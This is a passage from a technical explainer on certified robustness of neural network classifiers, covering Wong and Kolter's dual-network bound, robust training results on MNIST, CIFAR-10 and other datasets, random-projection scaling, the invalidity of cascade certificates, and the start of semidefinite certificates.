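| centre (0, 0), radius 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
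| centre (0.7, 0), radius 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

One could instead search for good slopes by gradient ascent on J, keeping each α between 0 and 1. Wong and Kolter pointed out that this problem is not convex, so the search may miss the best slopes, though every slope it tries gives a valid bound. They expected the best values to be mostly 0 or 1, and suggested computing the gradient at α = 0.5, then moving each slope to 0 or 1 according to the sign of its gradient. This shortcut works in both rows of the table, where J rises or falls steadily with α.

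They still mostly used the fixed slope in training, because a linear backward pass lets many bounds share computation. Fast-Lin, a verifier another group published in 2018, uses the same slope, while CROWN, also from 2018, adapts the slope to each neuron.

### Algorithm 1: bounding the hidden neurons

The dual network needs the pre-activation bounds l and u of every hidden neuron. Wong and Kolter computed these with the dual network too, in a procedure they called Algorithm 1. It starts at the input and goes through the network one layer at a time:

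1. Bound the first hidden layer directly. The input to each neuron is a linear function of the pixels, so it can differ from its unperturbed value by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. These bounds are exact.
2. Use the bounds to sort the neurons into always on, always off and unstable, and give them the slopes 1, 0 and u/(u − l).
3. Treat each neuron in the next layer as if it were the output of the network, and compute J for its input. This gives its lower bound l. Doing the same for the negative of its input, and reversing the sign of the result, gives its upper bound u.
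4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every hidden layer has bounds, then compute J for the margins.

The fixed slope saves a lot of computation in step 3 because it makes the backward pass linear. The values for the negative of a neuron's input are then the negatives of those for the input itself, so one calculation serves both bounds. Only the penalties differ, because they depend on the signs of these values. Algorithm 1 also reuses work between layers. If D is the diagonal matrix of one layer's slopes, the linear network up to that point is a product of weight matrices and D matrices. To reach the next layer, the algorithm multiplies the stored product by one more D and one more weight matrix instead of starting again from the output.

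The third neuron from the earlier example, with input z₁ + z₂ − 2.5, shows what the fixed slope adds to the error. The inputs again lie between −1 and 1. Algorithm 1 has an upper limit of 3 for z₁ + z₂ and a lower limit of −1, so it bounds the new neuron's input as follows:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear program with triangles | −2.5 | 0.5 |
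| True range | −2.5 | −0.5 |

As before, the triangles make the upper bound too high, so the neuron counts as unstable. The fixed slope also makes Algorithm 1's lower bound too low, so the neuron's triangle has an area of 0.875, compared with 0.625 in the linear program. The extra values this allows would carry into later layers. Salman and colleagues warned that such errors can become a serious problem in very deep networks, since each layer's bounds depend on those of all earlier layers.

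They also measured how much these shortcuts raise the certified error on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They compared using Algorithm 1 throughout with solving a linear program exactly for every bound, including those of the hidden neurons. For a network trained on the dual bound at ε = 0.1, the certified error was 18.32% with Algorithm 1 and 17.24% with the exact programs. For an adversarially trained network at the same radius, the figures were 71.34% and 61.59%. The shortcuts thus raised the certified error much less for the network trained on the dual bound.

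One way to bound hidden neurons with less computation is to keep a separate interval for each one and assume that all of them can reach their limits at the same time. In the example, this gives the third neuron a range of −2.5 to 1.5, with a looser upper bound than Algorithm 1 gives but a tighter lower bound. In deeper networks, the intervals can become too wide to be useful. Wong and Kolter tried them on one of their random networks at ε = 0.05, where the convex outer polytope is close to the true set. The first output ranged from 1.81 to 1.85, but the interval bounds were −11.68 and 13.47.

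### Why the cost grows quadratically

Some parts of J take little compute. To find the contribution of the image x, one can multiply x by the first weight matrix, then by the slopes, then by the next weight matrix, and so on, which takes a single pass with a single vector. The biases need only one vector per layer.

The perturbation term is harder because it involves absolute values. The entries of (1, −1) and (0, 0) both sum to zero, but the vectors' ℓ₁ norms are 2 and 0. Computing the norm therefore requires each pixel's separate effect, which takes one vector per pixel. The penalty is hard for a similar reason, since it counts only positive values of ν. It requires another vector for each unstable neuron, starting at that neuron's layer and continuing through the rest of the network.

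An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the ε = 0.1 network that Tjeng and colleagues checked had an average of 121 unstable neurons out of 4,804. Algorithm 1 would push an average of 784 + 121 = 905 vectors through that network for each image, while an ordinary prediction needs only one. If every ReLU were unstable, it would push 5,588.

In the worst case, the number of unstable neurons grows in proportion to the size of the network. A network with twice as many neurons then needs about twice as many vectors from its hidden layers, and each vector takes more work because it passes through a larger network. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* therefore describes the computation as quadratic in the number of hidden units. Training also needs a lot of memory, because computing the gradient of the bound requires the intermediate results for all these vectors. The same paper reports that training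 even the small MNIST network this way took gigabytes of memory.

Wong and Kolter called the pre-activation bounds by far the least scalable part of their approach. They considered it completely infeasible for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for which classifiers typically take about 150,000 input values per image. Convolutional layers help somewhat, since each pixel affects only nearby neurons in the early layers, so many entries are zero. Compressing the image before it enters the network would also reduce the number of vectors. Estimating the two expensive sums with random projections, which need only a fixed number of random vectors, made larger networks practical.

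## Training on the bound: the first certified convolutional networks

On an ordinary network, the dual bound J is usually too loose to certify anything. Wong and Kolter therefore put J into the training loss, so training adjusts the weights until the bound can certify most images. J consists of matrix products, absolute values and maxima, so a standard deep-learning library can compute how it changes with each weight.

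### The robust loss

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the true class t scores far above the others:

L(f, t) = log(1 + Σ exp(fⱼ − fₜ)), summed over all j ≠ t

Adding the same number to every score leaves this loss unchanged, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Increasing any difference fⱼ − fₜ increases the loss. Wong and Kolter use these two properties in Theorem 2 to turn bounds on the margins into a bound on the loss.

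Let Jⱼ be the dual bound on the margin over class j. For every allowed perturbation, fₜ − fⱼ is at least Jⱼ, so fⱼ − fₜ is at most −Jⱼ. Putting −Jⱼ into each exponent can therefore only increase the sum:

max { L(f(x + δ), t) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε } ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(−Jⱼ))

The right-hand side is the ordinary cross-entropy of a score vector with 0 for the true class and −Jⱼ for each rival. A programmer can thus keep the usual loss function and replace the network's output with this vector, as Locus Lab suggested. The argument also works for other losses with the same two properties, including the plain error count, for which the bound gives the certified error.

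In the two-neuron example with b = 2.5, the margin is 2.5 without a perturbation, 0.5 in the true worst case and −0.5 according to J. The corresponding losses are 0.08, 0.47 and 0.97. Ordinary training minimises the first loss, and training on the bound minimises the last.

With more than two classes, the robust loss has a second source of looseness. Each Jⱼ allows for the worst perturbation against its own rival class, and the loss combines these as if a single perturbation could be the worst against every class at once. But a change that makes a 4 look more like a 9 may well make it look less like a 0.

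Each training step runs Algorithm 1 to bound the hidden neurons, passes one vector per rival class through the dual network, computes the cross-entropy loss from the results and updates the weights by gradient descent. The gradient also has to pass through the pre-activation bounds, since they depend on the weights. Gradient descent may not reach the lowest possible loss, but the bound is valid for any weights.

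The linear program certified eight of the twelve points in Locus Lab's toy problem after ordinary training. The group then trained a network with the same architecture on the dual bound. This network classified all twelve points correctly by step 2,000, and the dual bound certified all twelve by step 3,500, even though it can't be tighter than the linear program.

### Certifying labelled examples and flagging attacks

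Wong and Kolter drew two corollaries from the theorem. The first is that a labelled example has a certificate if every Jⱼ is positive.

The second corollary gives the test described earlier for detecting attacks on a deployed classifier. The test computes the bounds for the predicted class instead of the true class and raises an alarm if any bound is negative.

The published error rates show roughly how many harmless images this flags. On the MNIST network trained at ε = 0.1, the certified error is 5.82% and the clean error is 1.80%. The network therefore classifies 4.02% of the test images correctly but can't certify them, and all of these raise a false alarm. The misclassified images may or may not raise one, so the detector flags between 4.02% and 5.82% of unaltered images. For the SVHN network described below, the same calculation gives 20% to 41%, which would make the detector hard to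 use.

An attacker can also trigger alarms on purpose, by making a small change that causes the detector to reject an image even though the prediction is still correct. This is possible because a certificate for the original image covers everything within ε of it, but an altered image at distance ε needs its own certificate, which has to cover points up to 2ε from the original.

### Results on four datasets

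For MNIST, Wong and Kolter used a network with two convolutional layers, of 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 units and the ten outputs. They trained it on one Titan X graphics card. They also trained classifiers for three other datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, and the human activity recognition dataset contains smartphone motion-sensor readings labelled with one of six activities, such as walking or sitting.

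| Dataset | Radius ε | Training | Clean error | PGD error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | on the bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | on the bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Activity recognition | 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
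| Activity recognition | 0.05 | on the bound | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | on the bound | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The 40.67% figure for SVHN comes from the paper's results table, but the text has 42.09%. Tjeng and colleagues measured a slightly higher clean error, 1.89%, for the published MNIST network.

On all four datasets, training on the bound greatly reduced both the PGD error and the certified error. The gap between the two was less than half a percentage point for activity recognition and almost seven points for SVHN. The certified error on MNIST was far below the 35% that the semidefinite method of January 2018 achieved at the same radius with a smaller network.

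It is less clear whether the MNIST network is more robust than an adversarially trained one. Tjeng and colleagues trained the same architecture on PGD attacks and got a clean error of 0.96% and a PGD error of 4.10%, both slightly lower than with training on the bound. Their exact verifier ran out of time on some images, so they could only place the worst-case error between 4.21% and 7.21%. For the network trained on the bound, the exact figure is 4.38%. The two networks may be about equally robust, but robustness is much easier to prove for the one trained on the bound.

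### Why the bound is tight after training

Adding a bias c to each neuron in the two-neuron example shows how training can tighten the bound. The neurons now compute max(x₁ + x₂ + c, 0) and max(x₁ − x₂ + c, 0), with both inputs still between −1 and 1 and the margin still b − z₁ − z₂. For c between −2 and 2, the dual bound is J = b − 1.5(2 + c).

| Bias c | True worst margin | Dual bound J | Gap | State of the neurons |
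|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | b | b | 0 | always off |
| −1 | b − 1 | b − 1.5 | 0.5 | unstable |
| 0 | b − 2 | b − 3 | 1 | unstable |
| 1 | b − 4 | b − 4.5 | 0.5 | unstable |
| 2 | b − 6 | b − 6 | 0 | always on |

Suppose training starts at c = 0. Lowering c by 1 improves the true worst margin by 1 and J by 1.5, because it also removes half a unit of looseness. Gradient descent on the bound therefore favours weights that make the network robust and weights that make the relaxation accurate. Training against an attack such as PGD does not directly encourage an accurate relaxation, since the attack runs the real network and never uses the triangles.

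The example also shows a possible drawback of this. At c = −2 the bound is exact, but the margin is b for every input, so the network can no longer distinguish between inputs.

Wong and Kolter found the same tendencies in their trained MNIST network. In all three hidden layers, only a small share of the neurons were unstable, and in the last layer about 90% were always off. The convolutional filters were highly sparse, and some were all zeros. Sparse filters help because smaller weights give the first-layer neurons narrower ranges, which are less likely to include zero.

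The exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues gives average counts per test image for this network and the adversarially trained one. Both have 4,804 ReLUs.

| Neurons at ε = 0.1 | Trained on the bound | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 1,553 | 3,383 |
| Always off | 3,130 | 875 |
| Possibly unstable | 121 | 546 |

Training on the bound left about 65% of the neurons always off, compared with 18% for adversarial training, even though the adversarial training also penalized large weights. For more than 95% of the test images, the verifier could determine whether the network trained on the bound was robust without trying any neuron both on and off.

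With so few unstable neurons, the shortcuts in the dual network also loosen the bound less. Wong and Kolter solved the linear program exactly and compared its minimum with J. The gap was very small for the network trained on the bound and much larger for networks with random weights or ordinary training.

On ordinary networks, even tiny ones, the fast bounds can fall far short of the true safe radius. Tjeng and colleagues compared several of these bounds, including Wong and Kolter's, with exact answers on MNIST networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons. For perturbations limited in the maximum norm, the best bound certified less than half of the true radius on average.

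These observations don't establish that sparse weights and stable neurons make a network easy to verify. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues tested this more directly in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) by encouraging both properties during adversarial training, without using Wong and Kolter's bound. With plain adversarial training on MNIST at ε = 0.1, an exact verifier proved robustness for only 19 of 100 images, even with an hour for each. After they penalised large weights and removed small ones, it proved robustness for 89% of the full test set with a limit of two minutes per image. Clean accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%.

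They then added a penalty for unstable neurons:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

If l and u have opposite signs, their product is negative and the penalty rises towards 1 as the neuron's range widens. If they have the same sign, the penalty is negative. Adding the penalty made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

The results of Xiao and colleagues also suggest that training on the bound reduces robustness somewhat at larger radii. At ε = 0.3, they proved that their MNIST network had a worst-case error of at most 19.32%, while Wong and Kolter's network, trained on the dual bound, had an exact worst-case error of 25.79%. At ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter's figure was lower, with an exact error of 4.38% compared with a proved limit of 5.67% for the network of Xiao and colleagues.

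A tight bound does not guarantee a useful classifier. Wong and Kolter trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units on the activity data at radii ε from 0.05 to 1, and attacked it with a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. At every radius, the certified error was within one percentage point of the error under this attack, so the bound was nearly exact. But at ε = 1 the clean error was about 82%, roughly that of a classifier that gives every input the same label.

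### Starting with a smaller radius

For some random starting weights, training at ε = 0.1 never produced a useful MNIST classifier. Wong and Kolter solved this by starting at ε = 0.05 and raising the radius in equal steps over the first 50 of the 100 passes through the data. Training then succeeded from every starting point that had failed at the full radius. For the networks trained at radii of 0.2 to 0.4, Tjeng and colleagues started at 0.01 and made 200 passes.

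The likely reason is that a network that ignores its input is easy to certify. A network that gives all ten digits the same score for every image has a robust loss of log 10, or about 2.3, at any radius. A network with random weights can have a much higher robust loss because the bound is so loose. Gradient descent can then reduce the loss quickly by shrinking weights and switching neurons off. Once a neuron is off throughout the allowed region of every training image, it no longer affects the loss, so the gradient gives no direction for switching it back on. In the two-neuron example, this happens when c goes below −2.

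At a smaller radius, fewer neurons are unstable and the bound is closer to the ordinary loss. The network can therefore learn to tell the digits apart before later steps adjust its weights further.

### Costs in computation and accuracy

Wong and Kolter estimated that their method took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. By that estimate, the MNIST network that took five hours to train on the bound would take about 20 seconds to 3 minutes with ordinary training.

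Clean accuracy fell modestly on MNIST but much more elsewhere. Clean error rose from 9.36% to 21.73% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 16.01% to 20.38% on SVHN, where the radius was only a tenth as large. Even the ordinary SVHN network made many errors, so both the network's size and the robust loss limited accuracy.

Accuracy also falls on MNIST as the radius grows. For the architecture with two convolutional layers, Tjeng and colleagues reported clean errors of 4.23% at ε = 0.2, 11.40% at 0.3 and 26.13% at 0.4. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.4 can remove most of the contrast between black and white. But a loose bound also keeps the network from fitting even its training images well, which is called over-regularisation.

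## Making the method scale: modular duals, random projections and cascades

Wong and Kolter's method only covered networks whose layers form a single chain, and the computation it needed grew quadratically with the size of the network. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, which they wrote with Frank Schmidt and Jan Hendrik Metzen, removed both limits. The paper also combined several networks into a "cascade" to lower the certified error further. Other researchers showed in 2022 that the certificates of cascades are invalid, so the paper's lowest error rates don't hold, though its results for single networks do.

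### A dual for each layer

Many image classifiers are not simple chains of layers. Residual networks, for example, have skip connections, which add one layer's output to a later layer's and make very deep networks easier to train. Wong and Kolter had derived the dual of a whole chain of linear layers and ReLUs. Wong, Schmidt and colleagues instead derived a dual for each type of layer. Their algorithm, AutoDual, combines these into the dual of the full network, much as deep-learning libraries build a network's gradient from the gradients of its layers.

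The starting point is the Fenchel conjugate. For a function f, it is the function

f*(y) = max over x of { xᵀy − f(x) }

Rearranging gives f(x) ≥ xᵀy − f*(y) for every x and y. So f*(y) is the smallest amount we can subtract from the linear function xᵀy to keep it from rising above f anywhere. For example, if f(x) = x², then f*(2) = 1, and the line 2x − 1 touches the parabola at x = 1 without crossing it.

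Let zᵢ be the output of layer i, counting linear layers and ReLUs separately, and let fⱼᵢ be the function that carries zᵢ to a later layer j. As in the weak duality argument, we give each layer's equation a vector of multipliers νᵢ and add the products to the objective. We then collect all the terms that contain zᵢ and let zᵢ take its worst value. This lowers the bound by

max over zᵢ of { Σ νⱼᵀfⱼᵢ(zᵢ) − νᵢᵀzᵢ },  summed over the later layers j

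This maximum is itself a Fenchel conjugate, of the function that is zero when the later values follow from zᵢ and infinite otherwise. A dual layer consists of a rule that computes νᵢ from the multipliers of later layers, and an upper limit hᵢ on the maximum. The bound on the margin is then

J = −xᵀν₁ − ε‖ν₁‖₁ − Σ hᵢ

where ν₁ is the vector that reaches the input, which the earlier formula for J called ν̂₁.

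For a linear layer Wz + b, the expression to maximise is zᵀ(Wᵀνᵢ₊₁ − νᵢ) + bᵀνᵢ₊₁. It has no upper limit unless νᵢ = Wᵀνᵢ₊₁, which leaves hᵢ = bᵀνᵢ₊₁. Linear layers therefore add no looseness to the bound.

For an unstable ReLU, we maximise over the triangle. The expression is linear in the neuron's input and output, so its maximum is at a corner. With the fixed slope, νᵢ = νᵢ₊₁ · u/(u − l), the corners (l, 0) and (u, u) both give −lνᵢ, and the corner (0, 0) gives zero. So hᵢ = −l · max(νᵢ, 0), which is the same penalty as before. The two dual layers therefore reproduce Wong and Kolter's dual network.

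The paper also gives a dual layer for batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread over a batch of images. At test time the mean and spread are constants, so the layer is linear. During training they depend on the other images in the batch. The theory doesn't cover this dependence, so the paper uses their current values as an approximation. Batch normalisation sometimes helped training converge, but it also loosened the bound by moving the ReLUs' inputs closer to zero.

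For activation functions such as the sigmoid, the paper uses conjugates from *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018), a method for verifying trained networks that have no skip connections. The paper's own experiments used only ReLUs.

### Skip connections run backwards

Suppose the output of layer j passes through weights Wⱼ to the next layer and also skips ahead to layer i, which adds it unchanged. Apart from the bias, the terms that contain zⱼ are

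zⱼᵀ(Wⱼᵀνⱼ₊₁ + νᵢ − νⱼ)

The maximum is finite only if νⱼ = Wⱼᵀνⱼ₊₁ + νᵢ. The dual network therefore has a skip connection that carries νᵢ back to layer j, reversing the original one, which carries zⱼ forward to layer i.

The dual network adds the contributions of both routes before the bound takes absolute values, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose the two-neuron network, with x₁ and x₂ again ranging from −1 to 1, also adds x₁ directly to the output. The margin becomes b + x₁ − z₁ − z₂. The route through the neurons still sends (1, 0) back to the input, while the skip connection sends (−1, 0). These sum to (0, 0), so the perturbation term is zero and only the penalty of 2 remains, giving J = b − 2. The true worst margin is b − 1. Bounding the two routes separately would give b − 3 for the neurons and −1 for x₁, or b − 4 in total.

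### Estimating norms with random vectors

The perturbation term and the penalty take the most computation in J because they need a separate vector for every pixel and every unstable neuron. Wong, Schmidt and colleagues replaced these vectors with a small number r of random ones, whose entries come from the standard Cauchy distribution. The median absolute value of this distribution is 1, but extreme values are so common that the average absolute value is infinite.

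Cauchy variables have a useful property called 1-stability. If R₁, …, Rₙ are independent standard Cauchy variables, the weighted sum v₁R₁ + … + vₙRₙ has the same distribution as one such variable multiplied by |v₁| + … + |vₙ|. The median absolute value of the sum is therefore the ℓ₁ norm of v. If R is a matrix with r random columns,

‖v‖₁ ≈ median of |vᵀR| over the r columns

The vector v = (1, −1) has an ℓ1 norm of 2. If the random columns are (0.4, −1.9), (−1.2, 0.5) and (3.0, 0.8), multiplying v by them gives 2.3, −1.7 and 2.2. The estimate of the norm is the median of their absolute values, 2.2.

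This saves computation because the dual network with fixed slopes is linear. One can push the random columns through it layer by layer without ever computing v, and the same r columns produce samples for every neuron in a layer at once. The penalty takes one more step. Since max(ν, 0) = (|ν| + ν)/2 and l is negative,

Σ l · max(ν, 0) = ½(Σ lν − Σ |lν|)

The first sum needs only one vector. The second is another ℓ₁ norm, so r random vectors with entries scaled by l can estimate it.

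The small MNIST network has three hidden layers, so with r = 10 this takes 10 vectors for the pixels and 11 for each hidden layer, 43 in all. Algorithm 1 would need an average of 905 for the trained network. Because r stays the same regardless of network size, the number of vectors no longer grows with the number of pixels or unstable neurons, and the paper describes the method's complexity as linear in the number of hidden units. Training also needs less memory, since the gradient only passes through the samples at the median.

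The result is only an estimate. *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l₁* (Li, Hastie and Church, 2007) showed that the sample median is too high on average, severely so for up to about 20 samples and negligibly above 50. For large r, the typical error is about π/(2√r) of the true norm, or 22% at r = 50. A single estimate can still be too low, which would make J too high and could make an image with an adversarial example appear certified.

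Training can tolerate such errors because they only add noise to the weight updates. At test time there are no gradients to store, so one can compute the bound exactly, which makes the certificate a proof. In the published reviews of *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, one reviewer objected that an estimated bound is not a bound and wanted the title to promise "statistical guarantees" instead. After reading the reply, the reviewer agreed that the test-time certificates don't need estimates, but still asked that the paper emphasise the role of probability.

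If a single exact computation takes too long, one can use the geometric mean of the samples instead. Li and colleagues proved limits on its chance of a large error. In the paper's example, the MNIST network of Wong and Kolter, one could be 99% sure that all 6,572 estimates are high enough by taking the largest of ten geometric means, each from 200 random vectors, and raising it by 28%. That requires 2,000 random vectors for an image with 784 pixels, so this option makes sense only for much larger inputs.

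### Results for single networks

On MNIST, the only dataset on which exact training was easy enough for a comparison, training with ten random vectors gave about the same test error as training with the exact bound. Each pass through the training data took less than a minute on one graphics card and used less than 700 MB of memory. In a separate test on one convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at just over 50,000 hidden units, while the random-vector method handled 4.2 million in under a second.

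The main experiments used 50 random vectors and three architectures. The small network is the one from Wong and Kolter's MNIST experiments. The large network has four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 512 units, and the residual network has four blocks with skip connections.

| Network | Dataset | Hidden units | Weights and biases | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | MNIST | 4,804 | 166,406 | 74 |
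| Small | CIFAR-10 | 6,244 | 214,918 | 48 |
| Large | MNIST | 28,064 | 1,974,762 | 667 |
| Large | CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 2,466,858 | 466 |
| Residual | MNIST | 82,536 | 3,254,562 | 2,174 |
| Residual | CIFAR-10 | 107,496 | 4,214,850 | 1,685 |

On CIFAR-10, the residual network had 17 times as many hidden units as the small one and took 35 times as long per pass. Its training run of 60 passes would have taken about 28 hours. Zhang, Chen and colleagues later found, in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), that this method took eight times as long and four times as much memory as their own on a small MNIST network. Their method uses interval bounds for the hidden layers, which take less computation.

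| Dataset | Radius ε | Network | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | small, exact training | 1.26% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | small | 1.37% | 4.99% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | large | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | small | 14.87% | 43.10% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | large | 12.61% | 45.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | small | 38.91% | 52.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | large | 31.28% | 46.59% |
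| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | residual | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | small | 72.24% | 79.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | large | 80.56% | 83.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | residual | 71.33% | 78.22% |

The largest advance was on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* had the best earlier certified error, 80%. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the best earlier certified error was Wong and Kolter's 5.82%. Some of the improvement on MNIST did not come from the new techniques, since exact training of the same small architecture now gave 4.48%, probably because of changes to the training schedule.

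At larger radii the results were much weaker. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, both networks did worse than the 35.03% that Tjeng and colleagues had reported for the small architecture after 200 passes of exact training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the residual network misclassified 71.33% of the photographs even without an attack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had no certificates, but it misclassified only 53% under the best attacks known at the time.

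Larger networks did not reliably help either. At ε = 8/255, the large network had higher clean and certified errors than the small one. In further MNIST tests at ε = 0.1, making a network eight times as wide lowered the certified error from 6.51% to 4.79%, but doubling the width again raised it to 5.27%, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Going from two to six convolutional layers lowered the certified error from 5.28% to 4.20%. Depth seems to matter differently for networks trained with interval bounds, where *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found that increasing width improved results but increasing depth did not.

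When perturbations are limited in Euclidean distance, the norm in the bound can be estimated using random vectors with normally distributed entries. The residual network's certified error on CIFAR-10 was 48.04% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255.

"Scaling provable adversarial defenses" stops at CIFAR-10, and ImageNet was still out of reach. The paper acknowledges the irony of its title in a footnote, but notes that its networks were more than ten times as large as any considered in earlier work on certified robustness.

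### Over-regularisation

Regularisation usually means penalising large weights during training so that a network doesn't fit its training data too closely. The bound J contains a penalty of this kind, −ε‖ν₁‖₁. In a network with one hidden layer, ν₁ is a product of the two layers' weights and the slopes between them, so the penalty grows with the weights and the radius ε.

An ℓ₁ penalty tends to push weights to exactly zero. In a linear classifier, if a pixel adds less than ε per unit of weight to the average margin, its best weight is zero. This is reasonable because an attacker can reduce the margin by ε per unit of weight. In a deeper network, the looseness of the relaxation adds to the penalty, so training can suppress weights worth keeping.

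Wong, Schmidt and colleagues reported that many filters and weights became exactly zero even in their large networks, so these networks were not using their full capacity. That would explain why extra capacity helped so little at larger radii. It doesn't fully explain why the large network did worse than the small one at ε = 8/255, since the residual network had even more hidden units and did slightly better than both.

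Zhang and colleagues later trained a small MNIST network on the convex relaxation while raising ε from 0 to 0.3, and tracked the size of the weights in the second convolutional layer. The weights did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they shrank slightly while the certified error began to climb. With their own method, the weights kept growing and the certified error did not rise significantly when ε reached 0.3. They conjectured that training on linear relaxations over-regularises networks, especially when ε is large.

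### Cascades

Wong, Schmidt and colleagues tried to get around over-regularisation by using several networks in sequence, called a cascade. After training each network, they removed every training image that it could certify and trained the next network on the rest. To classify a new image, the cascade runs the networks in order and returns the first certified prediction. If no network certifies its prediction, the released version returns the last network's answer.

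| Dataset | Radius ε | Networks | Clean error of cascade | Claimed certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | small | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | large | 3.18% | 3.42% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | small | 33.64% | 33.64% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | large | 35.24% | 41.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | small | 39.35% | 39.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | large | 36.08% | 38.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | residual | 35.93% | 36.41% |
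| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | small | 71.71% | 71.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | large | 79.14% | 79.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | residual | 70.77% | 70.95% |

Cascades had a lower claimed certified error than single networks in every case, but their clean error usually rose until it almost equaled the certified error. When a network classifies an image correctly but can't certify it, the cascade passes the image on to later networks, and one of them may certify a wrong answer. By the end, nearly every answer is certified, right or wrong. For example, the small MNIST network at ε = 0.1 misclassified 1.37% of the images and classified another 3.62% correctly without certifying them. Its cascade misclassified 3.13% and certified every correct answer.

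### Why the cascade certificates are invalid

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that a cascade's certificate can be wrong even if its member networks' certificates are all correct. A member's certificate does not guarantee that the cascade will still use that network after a small change to the input.

An example with a single number x as input and ε = 1 shows the problem. Network A outputs "8" if x is negative and "3" otherwise, so it has a certificate only at points more than 1 away from zero. Network B always outputs "3" and has a certificate everywhere. At x = −0.5, A has no certificate, so the cascade returns B's certified "3". At x = −1.2, which is 0.7 away from −0.5, A has a certificate for "8", so the cascade returns "8". Both networks' certificates are correct, but the cascade's output changes within ε of −0.5.

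Mangal and colleagues built an attack on this weakness. It looks for a small change after which an earlier network certifies a different answer, or after which the decision falls to a last network that gets it wrong. They ran it on the cascades that Wong, Schmidt and colleagues had released, whose error rates differ slightly from those in the paper:

| Dataset | Radius ε | Networks | Certified error of best single network | Claimed certified error of cascade | Error of cascade under attack |
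|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | small | 5.06% | 3.93% | 82.49% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | large | 4.45% | 3.73% | 86.73% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | small | 43.79% | 34.59% | 92.33% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | large | 41.98% | 34.50% | 90.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | small | 53.57% | 43.35% | 49.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | large | 47.35% | 35.13% | 41.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | small | 79.42% | 71.68% | 76.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | large | 83.96% | 79.17% | 82.85% |

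In every row, the error under attack is higher than the claimed certified error, so all eight claims are false. Mangal and colleagues also wrote that a cascade is almost always less robust than its best single member. Their results show this for the MNIST cascades in the table. On CIFAR-10, the error under attack was below the single network's certified error, so those cascades may still have been more robust, though a stronger attack could show otherwise.

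The residual cascade at ε = 2/255 was not attacked, because the released version contains only one network. Its claimed bound of 36.41% relies on the same faulty rule and is also invalid. The paper's abstract gives this figure and the 3.13% on MNIST as its main results. Single networks give the best valid bounds, 46.11% and 3.67% respectively.

Voting can soundly combine the certificates of several networks. Mangal and colleagues proved that the winning class is safe if its certified votes outnumber all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival, since only uncertified predictions can change within the radius. In a made-up example, three networks that each certify a different half of the images can together certify three quarters of them. On real datasets, Mangal and colleagues found it difficult to improve on a single network by voting.

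## Semidefinite certificates: tighter on some networks, costly on all

The triangle relaxation does not capture how neurons depend on one another. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues developed two certificates that cover many neurons jointly. The first, from January, gives an upper bound on how steeply the scores of a network with one hidden layer can change, and training can minimise this bound. The second, from November, applies to networks of any depth and gives useful bounds even for networks trained by other methods.

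Both use semidefinite programming, which optimises a linear function over positive semidefinite matrices. A matrix is positive semidefinite if there is a list of vectors such that the entry in row i and column j is the dot product of vectors i and j.

### The January certificate: bounding the gradient

Take a network with one hidden layer and first-layer weights W. Let v contain the rival class's output weights minus those of the true class. Leaving out biases, the rival's lead over the true class is g(x) = vᵀmax(Wx, 0), and an attack succeeds if it makes g positive. The certificate bounds g in three steps:

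g(x + δ) ≤ g(x) + ε · max ‖∇g‖₁ ≤ g(x) + ε · max tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s ≤ g(x) + (ε/4) · max ⟨M, P⟩

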